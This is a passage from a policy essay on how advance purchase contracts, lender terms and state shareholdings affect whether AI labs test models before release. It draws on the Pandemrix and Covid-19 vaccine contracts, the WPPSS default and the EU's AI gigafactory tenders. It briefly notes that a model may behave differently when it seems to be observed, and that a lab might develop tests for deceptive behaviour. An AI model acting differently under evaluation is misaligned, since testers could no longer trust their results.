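Even a purchase commitment with no deadline can push labs to hurry if several are competing for the same money. If the lab saw more than a 2.5 per cent chance that a rival would claim the €3 billion during the six months, it would do better to release at once. By the time the Serum Institute qualified, only $262 million of the pneumococcal fund remained uncommitted. Kremer and colleagues think that holding back some money for later tenders may have encouraged the institute to enter. A similar reserve would make an AI lab less afraid of finishing second, but for a product still far from market, it would also reduce the reward for getting there first.

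A larger commitment also makes delay more expensive. With no deadline, a six-month delay on a €6 billion commitment costs the lab €150 million, exactly what the testing is worth to it. Researchers found the same effect in American metal mines, where injuries rose when the metal became more valuable.

Paying only for tested models gives the strongest protection because it works even if the lab does not care about accidents. But the lab could still sell the model to other customers during testing. To prevent that, the contract would have to disqualify any model that the lab had released elsewhere before it passed the tests.

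The government could also spread its payments over several years and stop them after a serious accident. The lab would then have up to €3 billion more to lose, so the testing would be worth up to €90 million more to it.

All of this depends on who decides whether a model has passed. If the lab decides, the condition has little force. If the government decides, it might reject a good model to save money, or threaten to do so until the lab lowered its price, which would bring back the hold-up problem. It might also accept a poor model. Kremer and colleagues warn that once officials have set money aside for a product, they will care more about getting it to market than about saving the money. They also expect companies to lobby for specifications that suit their own products and exclude their rivals'. An independent certifier would protect the lab from unfair rejection and pressure on its price,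 and would also protect the public from a government that accepts a poor model because it is in a hurry.

### Whether a contract can specify a safe model

Vaccine trials measure how many people fall ill or suffer side effects, with and without the vaccine. Every approved dose should be the same, and regulators have decades of experience judging the results. Unlike a vaccine, an AI model has no fixed use, so testers can check whether it gives dangerous help with a list of tasks, but they can't try everything that millions of users will ask of it. The model may also behave differently when it seems to be under observation, and the developer may change it after the buyer has accepted it.

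An advance contract makes this harder, because the buyer writes the specification before the model exists. According to Kremer and colleagues, a product's characteristics are easier to predict when it is close to market. For distant products, they suggest that countries should pay part of the price themselves, so that donors don't waste money on something that meets the specification but nobody wants. A similar contribution from public bodies would help show whether an AI model was useful, but it would show much less about whether the model was safe, because many of the people it might harm would not be its customers.

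Any fixed list of tests would also create the problem that Holmstrom and Milgrom described. The lab would work on passing those tests and neglect dangers not on the list. Evaluators could keep some tests secret and add new ones as they learned more, but a lab can't easily plan for a standard that it hasn't seen and that may change, and investors would demand a higher return for that uncertainty.

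The contract would also have to specify what happens when the tests are inconclusive, as Anthropic's were for Claude Opus 4. If the government must pay unless testers find a danger, the lab gains from short and shallow tests. If the government pays only when testers have ruled the danger out, a lab with a harmless model might never be paid. A compromise would be to pay after an inconclusive result if the lab applied the protections it would use for a dangerous model, as Anthropic did.

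Testing is easier to specify in a contract than the model's safety. The contract could require the lab to give an independent evaluator full access for six months, enough computing power for the tests and a written answer to every serious finding. A careless evaluator could still miss a danger, and a model that passed might still cause harm. But the lab would no longer gain by cutting the tests short, as it does in the base case.

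### Europe's AI gigafactories

The EU is already using advance purchases to finance AI data centres. In July 2026 the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), the body that buys supercomputers for the EU and participating countries, invited bids to build seven AI gigafactories. The EU chose to buy computing time once the centres are working, so the companies that build them have to raise the money first. EU law would also have allowed it to contribute directly to the cost of the computing equipment, according to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026).

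The Digital Skills and Jobs Platform (2026), an EU website, says that up to €10 billion of public money should attract another €20 billion from private investors. Some of the finance may come from the European Investment Bank, which helped CERN pay for its collider. Digital Watch's *EU partners with EIB to support AI gigafactories* reports that the bank has agreed to help bidders turn their proposals into projects that lenders will finance, and may lend to them itself.

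EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) set out the terms:

| | Medium-sized centres | Large centres |
|---|---|---|
| Number planned | 4 | 3 |
| Minimum computing power at opening, in units of one Nvidia H100 chip | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Minimum after expansion | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| EU purchases in the first phase, per centre | Up to €100 million | Up to €200 million |
| Possible EU purchases after expansion, per centre | Up to €400 million more | Up to €800 million more |

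Participating countries must at least match the EU's money. The EU's own share can't exceed 17 per cent of what a consortium spends on computing equipment, so the public purchases together cover about a third of that cost.

Each centre must be ready within 18 months of signing the contract. Payments begin only after it has passed a technical audit, and they continue for five years. EuroHPC JU's *Info session AI Gigafactories* (2026), a preliminary briefing for bidders, describes quarterly payments for services already delivered. A large centre that received €400 million from the EU and its partner countries would earn about €20 million a quarter, and nothing while it was late. Any penalties beyond this lost income would go in the framework contract, which defines each side's rights and obligations. Later purchases also depend on whether the consortium has met its obligations, so a serious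 delay could put up to €1.6 billion at risk for a large centre.

These terms reward speed in building a data centre. The scoring also favours bids that make the newest chips available early. The audit checks whether the centre is ready to operate, not whether a model trained there is safe to release. Between 40 and 50 per cent of the computing time in the first contracts is for ready-to-use services, which can include existing AI models and safety filters, but the EU is not ordering a new frontier model. The call is therefore evidence of how governments write advance purchase contracts, but not of how such contracts affect decisions to release a model. A government that adapted these terms to buy models could keep the audit and the five years of payments, but the 18-month limit would become a release deadline.

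The promise to the builders is also only partly binding. The EU has committed €1 billion of its possible €5 billion, and the rest depends on its budget for 2028 to 2034. Bidders must still include a binding plan for the expansion, but the 12-month limit for carrying it out starts only when the money is available. The price of later computing time is also tied to the price they bid now, with adjustments for inflation and chip performance. A consortium that prepares a site for the larger centre therefore still faces the hold-up problem in the second phase, because it can't be sure that the public customers will buy more.

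The builders will also need other customers. EuroHPC JU estimates that each gigafactory will cost €4 to 5 billion or more, and Open Future warns that American cloud companies may become the main buyers. If a public lab took a large share of the computing time instead, the builders would probably want it to commit to fixed payments over several years. The lab would then owe those payments whether or not it had released a model, much as a borrower owes interest.

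In November 2026, EuroHPC JU moved the bidding deadline for medium-sized centres to February 2027 because some of the buyer countries had not finished their budget procedures, according to its *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). A deadline is easy to move at this stage because nobody has yet lent money against the contracts.

### When lenders rely on the promise

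Suppose the lab in the base case borrows €2 billion and plans to repay it from the government's €3 billion. The bank will want to be sure the government pays, so the loan terms may put the lab in default if the government cancels the purchase or hasn't accepted the model by a certain date. If the lab misses that date, the bank can demand the whole €2 billion before the lab has earned anything.

The loan's repayment date matters even if the purchase contract sets no deadline. The government might be glad to wait six months for better testing, which would cost the lab only €75 million. But if the loan is due in month three and the lab has no other cash, waiting could put the lab out of business. If the government did set a deadline, it might also be unable to extend it alone, because the purchase contract would be the bank's main security and the bank would probably insist on approving any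 change to it.

A government could avoid this by requiring the original loan agreement to pause repayments during approved safety tests, and by paying the interest itself. At 5 per cent, six months' interest on €2 billion is €50 million.

The government could also promise to pay on fixed dates whether or not the model was ready, under what lenders call a take-or-pay contract. The lab could then test for as long as it needed without missing a loan payment. But the government could no longer withhold money from a lab that never delivered, and it would have to be sure it could legally make such a promise.

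### The power plants that nobody had to pay for

The Washington Public Power Supply System (WPPSS), a joint agency of local public utilities and cities in Washington State, used promises of this kind to finance two nuclear plants. In 1976, 88 cities, utility districts and electricity cooperatives in the western United States each agreed to buy a share of whatever the plants could generate, and to pay even if the plants never worked. WPPSS then sold about $2.25 billion of bonds, which would cost about $7.2 billion to repay with interest.

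WPPSS stopped building the two plants in January 1982, when one was about 24 per cent complete and the other 16 per cent. By then it had spent almost as much as it had originally expected both to cost. The buyers' unconditional promises may have made it easier to keep borrowing as costs rose, but they did not necessarily cause the overrun.

The bondholders' trustee, Chemical Bank, sued to make the buyers pay. In *Chemical Bank v. WPPSS* (1983), the Supreme Court of Washington accepted that the state's cities and utility districts could buy electricity, but ruled that an unconditional duty to pay even if they received none was "hardly the purchase of electricity". The cities and districts could also build or buy power plants, but the court had never extended that authority to plants in which they owned no share. The court's later decision in the same case, *Chemical Bank v. Washington Public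 Power Supply System*, records that the trial court then ruled in favour of all 88 buyers. Witten and Hecht report in *Whoops, There Goes Washington* that losing the contracts led to a default on the whole $2.25 billion.

The promise failed because the buyers had no legal power to make it. Such promises can be valid, and the Supreme Court of Washington noted that South Carolina had passed a law expressly allowing its cities to make them. WPPSS had also financed three earlier plants at a lower interest rate because a federal agency took on the risk that they would not be completed. A health ministry that wanted to support a public AI lab might likewise have the power to buy software but not to guarantee the lab's debts. Lenders would want a clear law, or a guarantee from the finance ministry, before they relied on the health ministry's promise.

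Neither plant ever ran, so the case offers no direct evidence about safety. But doubt about payment could make a lab hurry. If the lab in the base case feared that a court ruling or a change of government would cancel its €3 billion, it would want to deliver the model and collect the money first. With no deadline in the contract, a 2.5 per cent chance of cancellation during the six months of testing would be enough to offset the lab's reason to wait.

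## Vaccines bought before they were approved

In 2009 and again in 2020, governments ordered pandemic vaccines before regulators had approved them. They wanted the doses urgently and took over much of the manufacturers' liability for injuries. If buying early makes developers or regulators cut safety work, there should be evidence of it in these two programmes.

### Contracts waiting for a pandemic

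Several European governments signed vaccine contracts before anyone knew which virus the vaccine would target. *The handling of the H1N1 pandemic* (Flynn, 2010), a report for the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, describes these as "sleeping contracts" that would take effect when the WHO declared a pandemic. The WHO did so on 11 June 2009, for a new strain of H1N1 influenza commonly called swine flu.

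Only a month earlier, the WHO had revised its description of a pandemic, removing the requirement for "enormous numbers of deaths and illness" and allowing for mild pandemics. The WHO maintained that it had never changed the basic definition, but Flynn thought the timing highly inappropriate. The new wording meant that governments could be committed to buying vaccine for a mild disease, and swine flu turned out milder than officials had feared. France had ordered 94 million doses, according to Pharmaceutical Commerce's *Swine Flu (H1N1) Pandemic Spreads Huge Vaccine Orders* (2009). It cancelled 50 million of them in January 2010.

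The US government placed a $190 million order with Sanofi Pasteur in May 2009 without waiting for the WHO, using an existing stockpile contract (Wright, 2009). In July it committed another $884 million for vaccine ingredients.

Many governments also indemnified the manufacturers, promising to pay damages the companies would otherwise owe. *Pandemrix vaccine* (Doshi, 2018) lists Canada, the United States, Britain, France and Germany among them. The American government had already taken on manufacturers' liability in its 1976 swine flu programme. In the draft resolution, Flynn objected that such terms let companies keep the profits while the public carries the risks.

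### A licence based on another virus

Pandemrix, made by GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), became the most widely used swine flu vaccine in Europe. It reached the public quickly because the EU's drug regulator, the European Medicines Agency, had prepared a shortcut, which it explains in its *Pandemic report and lessons learned* (2011). Before any pandemic, a company tested a "mock-up" vaccine containing a flu strain few people had been exposed to, which for Pandemrix was H5N1 bird flu. The agency reviewed the results and authorised the mock-up. When the pandemic came, the company swapped in the pandemic strain and kept the rest of the recipe, and the agency assumed that the mock-up's results would predict the new vaccine's safety.

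The agency cleared Pandemrix on 29 September 2009, five months after scientists identified the virus. By then it had reviewed trials with more than 6,000 people (Arlett, 2018, *Rapid response to BMJ*). The trial data had gaps for some age groups of children and for pregnant women, two of the groups most at risk from swine flu, so the agency at first limited its advice on vaccinating these groups. It continued to review trial results as they arrived, and each manufacturer had to run a safety study of 9,000 people after authorisation.

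The shortcut therefore moved some safety work to before the pandemic and some to after the vaccine's release. The agency had started preparing for a pandemic in 2003 and had discussed vaccine development with the industry for years. The shortcut was public policy, not a concession GSK won in 2009 because it had orders to fill, though the purchase contracts may have added to the demand for speed.

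### Narcolepsy

Narcolepsy is a chronic disorder in which people fall asleep suddenly during the day and may lose control of their muscles. In December 2009 a Finnish neurologist suspected a link between Pandemrix and one child's illness. According to *Narcolepsy and H1N1 influenza immunology a decade later*, the concern became public only in August 2010, long after the vaccination campaigns had ended. Doshi cites an estimate that more than 1,300 of the roughly 30 million people vaccinated across Europe were affected.

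*Safety of Influenza A H1N1pdm09 Vaccines* reports a pooled estimate of one extra case of narcolepsy per 18,400 doses in children and adolescents, and one per 181,000 in adults. National estimates for young people varied widely. The figures below come from *Risk of Narcolepsy Associated with Inactivated Adjuvanted (AS03) A/H1N1 (2009) Pandemic Influenza Vaccine in Quebec*, which compares its result with those of European studies.

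| Place | Vaccine | Extra cases per million vaccinated |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | Pandemrix | 90 |
| Finland | Pandemrix | 63 |
| Ireland | Pandemrix | 53 |
| Sweden | Pandemrix | 36 |
| England | Pandemrix | 18 |
| Quebec, all ages | Arepanrix | About 1 |

GSK made Arepanrix, a very similar vaccine, at a factory in Quebec. It contained the same adjuvant, an ingredient that strengthens the immune response. The Quebec estimate rests on only 24 cases of narcolepsy, and swine flu itself may have caused some of them, but the researchers could reasonably rule out a risk as high as in some European countries. Canada had also indemnified GSK, so an indemnity alone can't explain why so many more young people in Europe developed narcolepsy.

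Governments and insurers have paid much of the compensation. The journalist Anne Kauranen reports that a Finnish insurance pool paid about €14.75 million to 236 patients and turned down another 131. According to The Irish Times' *Boy who developed ‘rare sleep disorder’ after swine flu jab*, Ireland had indemnified GSK, and a boy who sued both settled for €1.2 million, half the full value of his claim. The same terms were to apply to about 80 cases.

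### The dispute over early warnings

Doshi argues in *The BMJ*, a medical journal, that GSK and the health authorities had signs of trouble months before anyone reported narcolepsy. He draws on internal GSK reports that emerged in an Irish lawsuit. By late November 2009 the company had received 1,138 reports of serious illness or death after Pandemrix, or 76 per million doses. By the end of March 2010 the rate was 72 per million, seven times the combined rate for Arepanrix and a GSK vaccine without the adjuvant. He found no public warning about the difference and no clear evidence that anyone had investigated it. GSK declined to answer his questions because of the lawsuits.

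The British medicines regulator, the MHRA, replied that doctors and patients report suspected side effects at rates that vary widely between countries. Britain had publicised its reporting system during the pandemic, and its reporting rate for Pandemrix was similar to that for routine vaccines. The MHRA added that later studies did not support a link between the vaccine and the other serious conditions in Doshi's article. Arlett, who ran drug safety monitoring at the European Medicines Agency, called the comparison scientifically invalid. Both regulators had published regular summaries of the reports.

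The regulators have the better argument about narcolepsy. The GSK report that Doshi reproduces does not list it, it takes months to develop and diagnose, and Doshi accepts that the reports can't establish cause and effect. But he is right that somebody should have examined a sevenfold difference in reporting rates between two nearly identical vaccines. The European Medicines Agency told him it had no method for comparing these rates between products, and its public updates gave the number of reports but not the rate.

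An indemnity could make this problem worse, because a government that has agreed to pay for injuries saves money if nobody proves them. The documents Doshi describes don't show that this motive influenced the monitoring.

### What governments paid for Covid-19 vaccines

The Covid-19 contracts were much larger. According to the European Court of Auditors' *EU COVID-19 vaccine procurement* (2022), the European Commission had signed 11 contracts by November 2021, worth about €71 billion for up to 4.6 billion doses. It signed eight of them before regulators had approved the vaccine. Unlike the pneumococcal scheme, these contracts provided money while the vaccines were still in development.

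| | EU | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid before approval | Over €2.55 billion in down payments | £914 million in down payments | Varied: Moderna received about $950 million for development, while Pfizer's $1.95 billion order paid only on delivery |
| If the vaccine failed | The EU might not recover the whole down payment | Three of five early contracts required a full or partial refund | The government had no refund of money already spent on development; Pfizer would receive nothing |
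| Who paid for injuries | Member states, unless the company was grossly negligent, acted with wilful misconduct or broke manufacturing rules | The government, through an indemnity | A public compensation programme; people could not sue the companies except for wilful misconduct |

An EU citizen could still sue a manufacturer, but the member state would normally pay the damages and the company's legal costs. The European Court of Auditors reports that the industry had pressed for American-style immunity, which the EU's negotiators refused.

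The early contracts put little pressure on companies to finish by a certain date. Most of the EU's delivery schedules were provisional, and four of its 11 contracts exempted the company from liability for delays. Only four of the later ones reduced the price for late doses. None of the early British contracts penalized lateness. The Commission had to take AstraZeneca to court when it delivered only 30 million of the 120 million doses due in early 2021, but that dispute was about manufacturing, not trials.

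Pfizer and Moderna allow a rough comparison of two forms of finance. The US government paid for much of Moderna's development and bought doses in advance, while Pfizer and its German partner BioNTech would receive American money only if regulators authorised their vaccine. Both companies ran trials with tens of thousands of people, and US regulators authorised the vaccines a week apart, on 11 and 18 December 2020. The comparison covers only two vaccines, and BioNTech also had a German grant, but it offers no evidence that advance funding led to less thorough trials.

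Some buyers paid for vaccines they never approved. CureVac signed an EU contract in November 2020 and withdrew its vaccine a year later after disappointing trial results. The European Court of Auditors counts the EU's down payment to CureVac as a cost. The United States committed up to $1.2 billion to AstraZeneca's vaccine but never authorised it.

### Steps that ran in parallel

Vaccine development usually takes 10 to 15 years. The US programme, Operation Warp Speed, shortened this partly by paying companies to do several steps at once. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), an audit for Congress, found that companies started large-scale manufacturing during their trials, combined some trial phases and ran others at the same time. Some phases overlapped with animal studies. In Europe, the European Medicines Agency reviewed trial data as it arrived instead of waiting for a complete application.

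Early manufacturing put only money at risk, because the company or the government threw the doses away if a vaccine failed. Overlapping animal and human studies could put volunteers at risk, because they could receive a vaccine before researchers had all the animal results. Companies still completed the large trials, but they had much less time to observe volunteers before the public received the vaccine.

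Two companies also paused trials for possible safety problems while holding government contracts. AstraZeneca halted its trials in September 2020 after a volunteer developed a neurological illness, and its American trial did not resume for almost seven weeks. Johnson & Johnson paused its trial for 11 days in October. Independent safety boards and regulators were monitoring the trials, so the sponsors could not have ignored such events.

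An AI lab could safely copy part of this approach by renting computing capacity, training its customers' staff and preparing its support service while testing was still under way. If the government paid for these preparations, the lab would earn money sooner after passing the tests, without having tested less. Letting some customers use the model during testing would be harder to justify, because a dangerous model might harm people who had not volunteered.

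### Two months of follow-up

In the autumn of 2020, President Trump wanted a vaccine before the election on 3 November. Pfizer's chief executive had said that the company might know by the end of October whether its vaccine worked. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had drafted guidance asking companies to follow at least half of their trial participants for two months or more after the last dose before any emergency authorisation. The agency reasoned that most serious reactions to a vaccine begin within six weeks.

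The White House delayed the guidance for about two weeks. On 6 October the FDA included the requirement in briefing papers for its outside advisers, and the White House then let the agency publish the full guidance. Trump called the guidance a "political hit job" because it made authorisation before the election almost impossible.

Pfizer announced on 9 November that its vaccine worked and applied for authorisation on 20 November, once it had enough follow-up. Covid-19 was killing more than a thousand Americans a day during those 11 days, but the FDA judged that longer observation and public confidence in the vaccine justified a short delay.

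The manufacturers had taken the same position a month before the guidance came out. On 8 September the chief executives of nine companies, including Pfizer, Moderna and AstraZeneca, pledged to follow the standards of expert regulators such as the FDA, and to seek authorisation only after a large trial had shown that their vaccine was safe and effective. They gave up little by making this promise, because they could not sell a vaccine without authorisation anyway. But the pledge made it harder for any of them to accept a quick political approval, and it reassured each company that its rivals would not accept one either.

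A legal power to block a product protects the public only if officials are willing to use it, and the FDA had not always resisted pressure so well. In March 2020 it authorised emergency use of hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that Trump had promoted for Covid-19. It withdrew the authorisation in June because the drug was unlikely to work.

### Whether longer trials would have found the rare harms

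If a side effect occurs in one of every N people, a trial must vaccinate about 3 × N people to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one case. The last column of the table uses this rule. About half of the people counted in the Covid-19 trial sizes received a placebo or a comparison vaccine.

| Vaccine | People in trials before first use | Harm found later | Approximate rate | Vaccinated people needed |
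|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemrix | Over 6,000 | Narcolepsy | 1 in 18,400 young people | 55,000 young people |
| Pfizer–BioNTech | 44,000 | Inflammation of the heart muscle | 1 in 9,400 boys aged 16 and 17, after the second dose | 28,000 boys of that age |
| AstraZeneca | 24,000 | Blood clots with low platelets | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| Johnson & Johnson | 44,000 | Blood clots with low platelets | 1 in 260,000 | 780,000 |

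Even if all 6,000 people in the Pandemrix trials had been children, the chance of a single extra case of narcolepsy would have been only about 28 per cent. Observing the same people for longer would have helped a little, because narcolepsy develops slowly, but detecting the risk would also have required trials many times larger. The MHRA goes further and states that no clinical trial could have detected it.

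The Covid-19 vaccine trials were too small to show that the vaccines could cause heart inflammation and clots. Two months was long enough, because the inflammation usually began within a week of a dose and the clots within about three weeks. Johnson & Johnson's October pause concerned a young man with a clot in his brain. Investigators found no clear link to the vaccine, and his illness looked like part of a pattern only after millions of people had been vaccinated.

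Delaying the vaccine would also have caused deaths. Quebec's main wave of swine flu peaked three weeks before its vaccination campaign did, so the vaccine was already late. A trial large enough to detect narcolepsy would probably have finished after the pandemic. For harms this rare, monitoring after release does more good than a longer trial, if somebody acts on the reports.

An AI lab can run a million automated tests in less time than a hospital needs to recruit a few hundred volunteers for a trial. It can therefore easily find a failure that occurs once in 18,400 conversations if the tests resemble real use, which they may not. A single misuse of an AI model might also harm thousands of people, whereas a vaccine injury affects one patient, so a lab can rely less than a vaccine maker on discovering its mistakes after release.

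### The contract, the liability shield and the regulator

The safety record of these vaccines has three possible explanations. Early contracts may do little harm to testing, companies may behave carefully even when someone else pays for injuries, or regulators may have prevented the damage that the contracts and indemnities would otherwise have caused.

The evidence from these contracts is fairly reassuring. Companies with advance funding still paused trials, and CureVac gave up on a vaccine that governments had already ordered. But few of the early contracts punished lateness, so they are not evidence of how a lab would behave if it stood to lose everything by missing a date.

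The effect of the liability shield is harder to isolate. The EU and the United States gave companies different legal protection, but a company could use the same trial to apply for approval in both places, so the trials can't show whether weaker protection would have led to more testing. Large drug companies also had other products and a reputation to protect, which would give them a reason to be careful even with complete immunity.

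The regulator is the most convincing explanation because companies could not sell a vaccine without its approval. A company that stopped its trial early would have had no approved vaccine to deliver. Russia approved Sputnik V in August 2020, before its large trial had begun, which suggests what can happen when a government wants a vaccine quickly and its regulator does not insist on waiting. Regulation also has limits, as the European Medicines Agency followed its own procedure for Pandemrix and still could not detect the risk.

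The base case shows how the purchase contract, the indemnity and the regulator interact. With a €3 billion purchase contract and no deadline, the lab tests the model before release, because testing is worth €150 million to it and waiting costs €75 million. If the government then agrees to cover four-fifths of the lab's losses from an accident, testing is worth €30 million to the lab, and it releases the model at once. If a regulator forbids release until the six months of testing are complete, the lab has to test however much the indemnity covers, so the indemnity does the most harm where no regulator can block a release.

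### Which of these an AI lab would have

A public AI lab could easily have an advance contract. It might also be shielded from liability, either because a government promised to cover its losses or because nobody could trace the harm back to its model. In most countries it would not need a regulator's approval before releasing a model.

In early December 2026 the British business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a law requiring independent tests of advanced models. He warned that acting alone could restrict Britain's access to foreign technology, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026).

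The United States has a voluntary system for reviewing AI models before release. *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (Tech Times, 2026) reports that a presidential order in June invited companies to give national security agencies early access to models with strong hacking abilities, but gave the government no power to approve or block a launch. OpenAI agreed to take part (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release*). *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) reports that in July it was still unclear which models the system would cover and whether companies could really refuse.

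American states have gone further on disclosure than on approval. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes laws in California, New York and Illinois on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A draft US Senate bill would come closer to giving the government the FDA's power. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that negotiators wanted to let the federal government stop the release of unsafe models and to override state AI laws.

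The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. Under the Act, the Commission can order a model off the market, but developers don't need its approval before release. China comes closest to a system of prior approval. Since 2023 it has required many AI services for the public to pass a security assessment and register before launch, although much of that assessment concerns banned political content.

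A purchase contract that pays only for independently tested models could partly replace a regulator if it allowed enough time for the tests. If testing reduced the risk evenly over the six months of the base case, a 30-day review like the American one would provide only about a sixth of that reduction.

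## The state as shareholder

A government with no legal power to block a dangerous model might gain that power by owning part of the lab. Shares also suit a lab that needs time, because they have no repayment date or delivery deadline. But shareholders profit when a company sells more, so a state that buys shares to make a lab more careful may come to want it to move faster.

### What each kind of holding lets a state demand

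| Holding | What the state can demand | What the state earns |
|---|---|---|
| Full ownership | It appoints the board, sets the lab's goals and can order a delay | All of the profit, less any losses it covers |
| Minority stake | A vote in proportion to its shares, and sometimes a board seat | Its share of any profit |
| Golden share | A veto over decisions listed in the company's charter | Usually nothing |
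| Wealth-fund holding | Usually a small vote, which the fund's managers use to protect its returns | Its share of any profit, paid to the fund |

The terms of a state's stake in a company affect its influence more than the size of the stake. When the US government took about 10 per cent of the chip maker Intel in 2025, it took no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. In 2021 a Chinese state-backed company bought only 1 per cent of a Beijing subsidiary of ByteDance, TikTok's owner, and received one of the subsidiary's three board seats. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) notes that Chinese state investments in AI firms often come with rights over decisions.

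A golden share seems to suit safety best because a lab's charter could require the government's consent to release any model above a certain level of danger, and the government would have no financial reason to agree. But a veto doesn't provide the lab with money or ensure that it tests well during a delay. Officials may also use a veto for whatever voters notice most. The US government received a golden share in US Steel when a Japanese company bought it in 2025. A few months later, US Steel dropped a plan to stop processing steel at an Illinois plant after the administration objected.

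European governments are less free to create such vetoes. The EU's Court of Justice has struck down several golden shares, including Britain's in the airport operator BAA, because they discouraged investors from other member states. In 2002 it upheld Belgium's golden shares in two gas companies. Belgium could object only after a company had made a decision, within a fixed time and to protect energy supplies, and the companies could appeal to a court. A veto over AI models would probably need similar limits, such as a published list of the dangers that justify an objection and a deadline for making one.

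### Patience and public harm

The case for state equity is that a state can wait longer for returns and has reason to care about people outside the company. It borrows more cheaply than almost any firm and doesn't have to impress investors before the next funding round. If a model caused a disaster, the state would pay for much of the emergency response.

In the base case, six more months of testing are worth €3 billion to the public and €150 million to the lab. Suppose the delay would cost the lab €1.5 billion in value, because customers would sign with rivals and the model would have less time to earn money before it became outdated. The public would also lose €1 billion in delayed benefits.

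| Who decides | Value of testing | Cost of delay | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers told to maximise the lab's value | €150 million | €1.5 billion | Release |
| A minister who counts every public cost and benefit of a wholly state-owned lab | €3 billion | €2.5 billion | Test |
| A minister who counts only the treasury's 5 per cent stake | €7.5 million | €75 million | Release |

Buying more shares would not change the decision of a minister who considered only the treasury's return, because the value of testing and the cost of delay would grow by the same proportion. A minister who counted all the costs and benefits would test the model, but the decision would be fairly close. An accident might happen years after the minister has left office, and a minister who gave it less than five-sixths of its proper weight would release the model without testing it.

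A government can own a lab without a minister making its decisions. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, advises governments to set goals for state-owned companies and let their boards run them. This protects the companies from political interference, but a board whose only goal is to increase the company's value would release a model just as a private board would. For the board to act differently, the state would have to make safety one of the lab's formal goals.

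Private co-owners make this harder. If they held 70 per cent of the lab, a six-month delay would cost them €1.05 billion, and they might sue directors who had agreed to it for the public's sake. The state could reduce that risk by putting the safety duty in the charter before it sold any shares. Investors would then know about the duty when they bought, and would presumably pay less for their shares.

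The French electricity company EDF shows that a mostly state-owned company can accept a very expensive delay. In late 2021, when the state held about 84 per cent of its shares, EDF found cracks in safety-related pipes and shut several of its largest reactors. It kept others offline for checks and repairs during the energy crisis of 2022, when its nuclear output was the lowest in more than 30 years, and it lost €17.9 billion that year. But France also has an independent nuclear regulator that could have closed the reactors, so it is hard to attribute EDF's caution to its main shareholder. Also in 2022, the government made EDF sell more electricity to its competitors at a low price to hold down household bills, and EDF demanded more than €8 billion in compensation.

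### When private owners cut quality

Oliver Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny set out the best-known economic argument for public ownership in *The Proper Scope of Government* (1997). A government wants a service, such as running a prison, but can't write a contract that covers everything that makes the service good. The manager can work on both ideas that cut costs but harm quality and ideas that improve quality.

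A private owner may make any cost cut the contract allows and keep the whole saving. To earn anything from better quality, the owner has to renegotiate with the government and split the gain. A public manager needs the government's approval both to cut costs and to improve quality. Because the government could carry out part of the manager's idea under someone else, the manager has less bargaining power than a private owner and gets a smaller share of the gain.

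Let c be what a cost cut saves, b the harm it does to quality, and β the value of a quality improvement. The rewards are then:

| | Reward for a cost cut | Reward for a quality improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Private owner | c | β ÷ 2 |
| Public manager | λ × (c − b) ÷ 2 | λ × β ÷ 2 |

Here λ, a number between 0 and 1, is the share of the gain that the government could not get without this manager. The private owner ignores b and so cuts too much. The public manager takes b into account but has little reason to look for ideas of either kind.

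Suppose a lab could replace its outside testers with an automated check. This would save €40 million, do €30 million of harm and take €15 million of effort to set up, so society would lose €5 million. A private owner would make the switch to gain the €40 million. If λ is a half, a public manager would receive only a quarter of the €10 million difference between the saving and the harm, and would not make the switch. Suppose instead that the lab could develop a better test for deceptive behaviour, worth €50 million, with €20 million of effort. The private owner would receive €25 million and develop it, but the public manager would receive only €12.5 million and would not.

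Hart, Shleifer and Vishny conclude that public ownership works best where cost cuts can do great harm and new ideas for improving quality matter little. They apply this to American prisons, where private operators save money mainly by spending less on guards, which may lead to more violence. An AI lab meets the first condition, since skimping on tests could do enormous harm. It doesn't meet the second, because testers badly need better methods, and a public lab may be slow to invent them.

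The model also assumes that the government will refuse a harmful cut. This is doubtful if ministers want something else from the lab.

### What ministers want to see

A minister who has spent billions on a lab may want a model to show for it before the next election, because voters can see a launch but not an accident that testing prevented.

India's state medical research council developed the Covid-19 vaccine Covaxin with a private company, Bharat Biotech, and was to receive a royalty on sales. In July 2020, before human trials had begun, the council's head wrote to trial hospitals that the council planned to launch the vaccine by 15 August, India's Independence Day. Scientists objected, and the council replied that it had only wanted to cut red tape. The vaccine did not launch that August, but India's regulator authorised it in January 2021, before the main trial had produced efficacy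 results.

A state that owns a lab may also regulate it less strictly. A government with no shares in the lab would weigh €3 billion of safety against €1 billion of delayed benefits, and see a net gain of €2 billion from insisting on testing. A government that owns the whole lab would also subtract the €1.5 billion the lab loses, which leaves a net gain of €500 million. Much of that €1.5 billion might only be business that moved to other companies, which is no loss to the public if those companies are domestic, but the ministry that owns the lab would still see it as a loss.

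Konisky and Teodoro (2016), in *When Governments Regulate Governments*, describe further reasons why regulators may treat public bodies gently. A fine on a public body takes money from the taxpayers whom the regulator serves, and a threat of closure is rarely believable. They point out that the US Environmental Protection Agency could hardly put the Navy out of business. Public bodies also have political allies. The Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal power company, fought environmental laws that blocked its Tellico Dam, lost in court, and then won an exemption from Congress.

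Konisky and Teodoro quote a conclusion that the political scientists James Q. Wilson and Patricia Rachal drew from such cases in 1977: "Large-scale public enterprise and widespread public regulation may be incompatible". A government could reduce the conflict by giving the shares to one ministry and the power over releases to an independent agency, though both would still answer to the same cabinet.

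### The expectation of rescue

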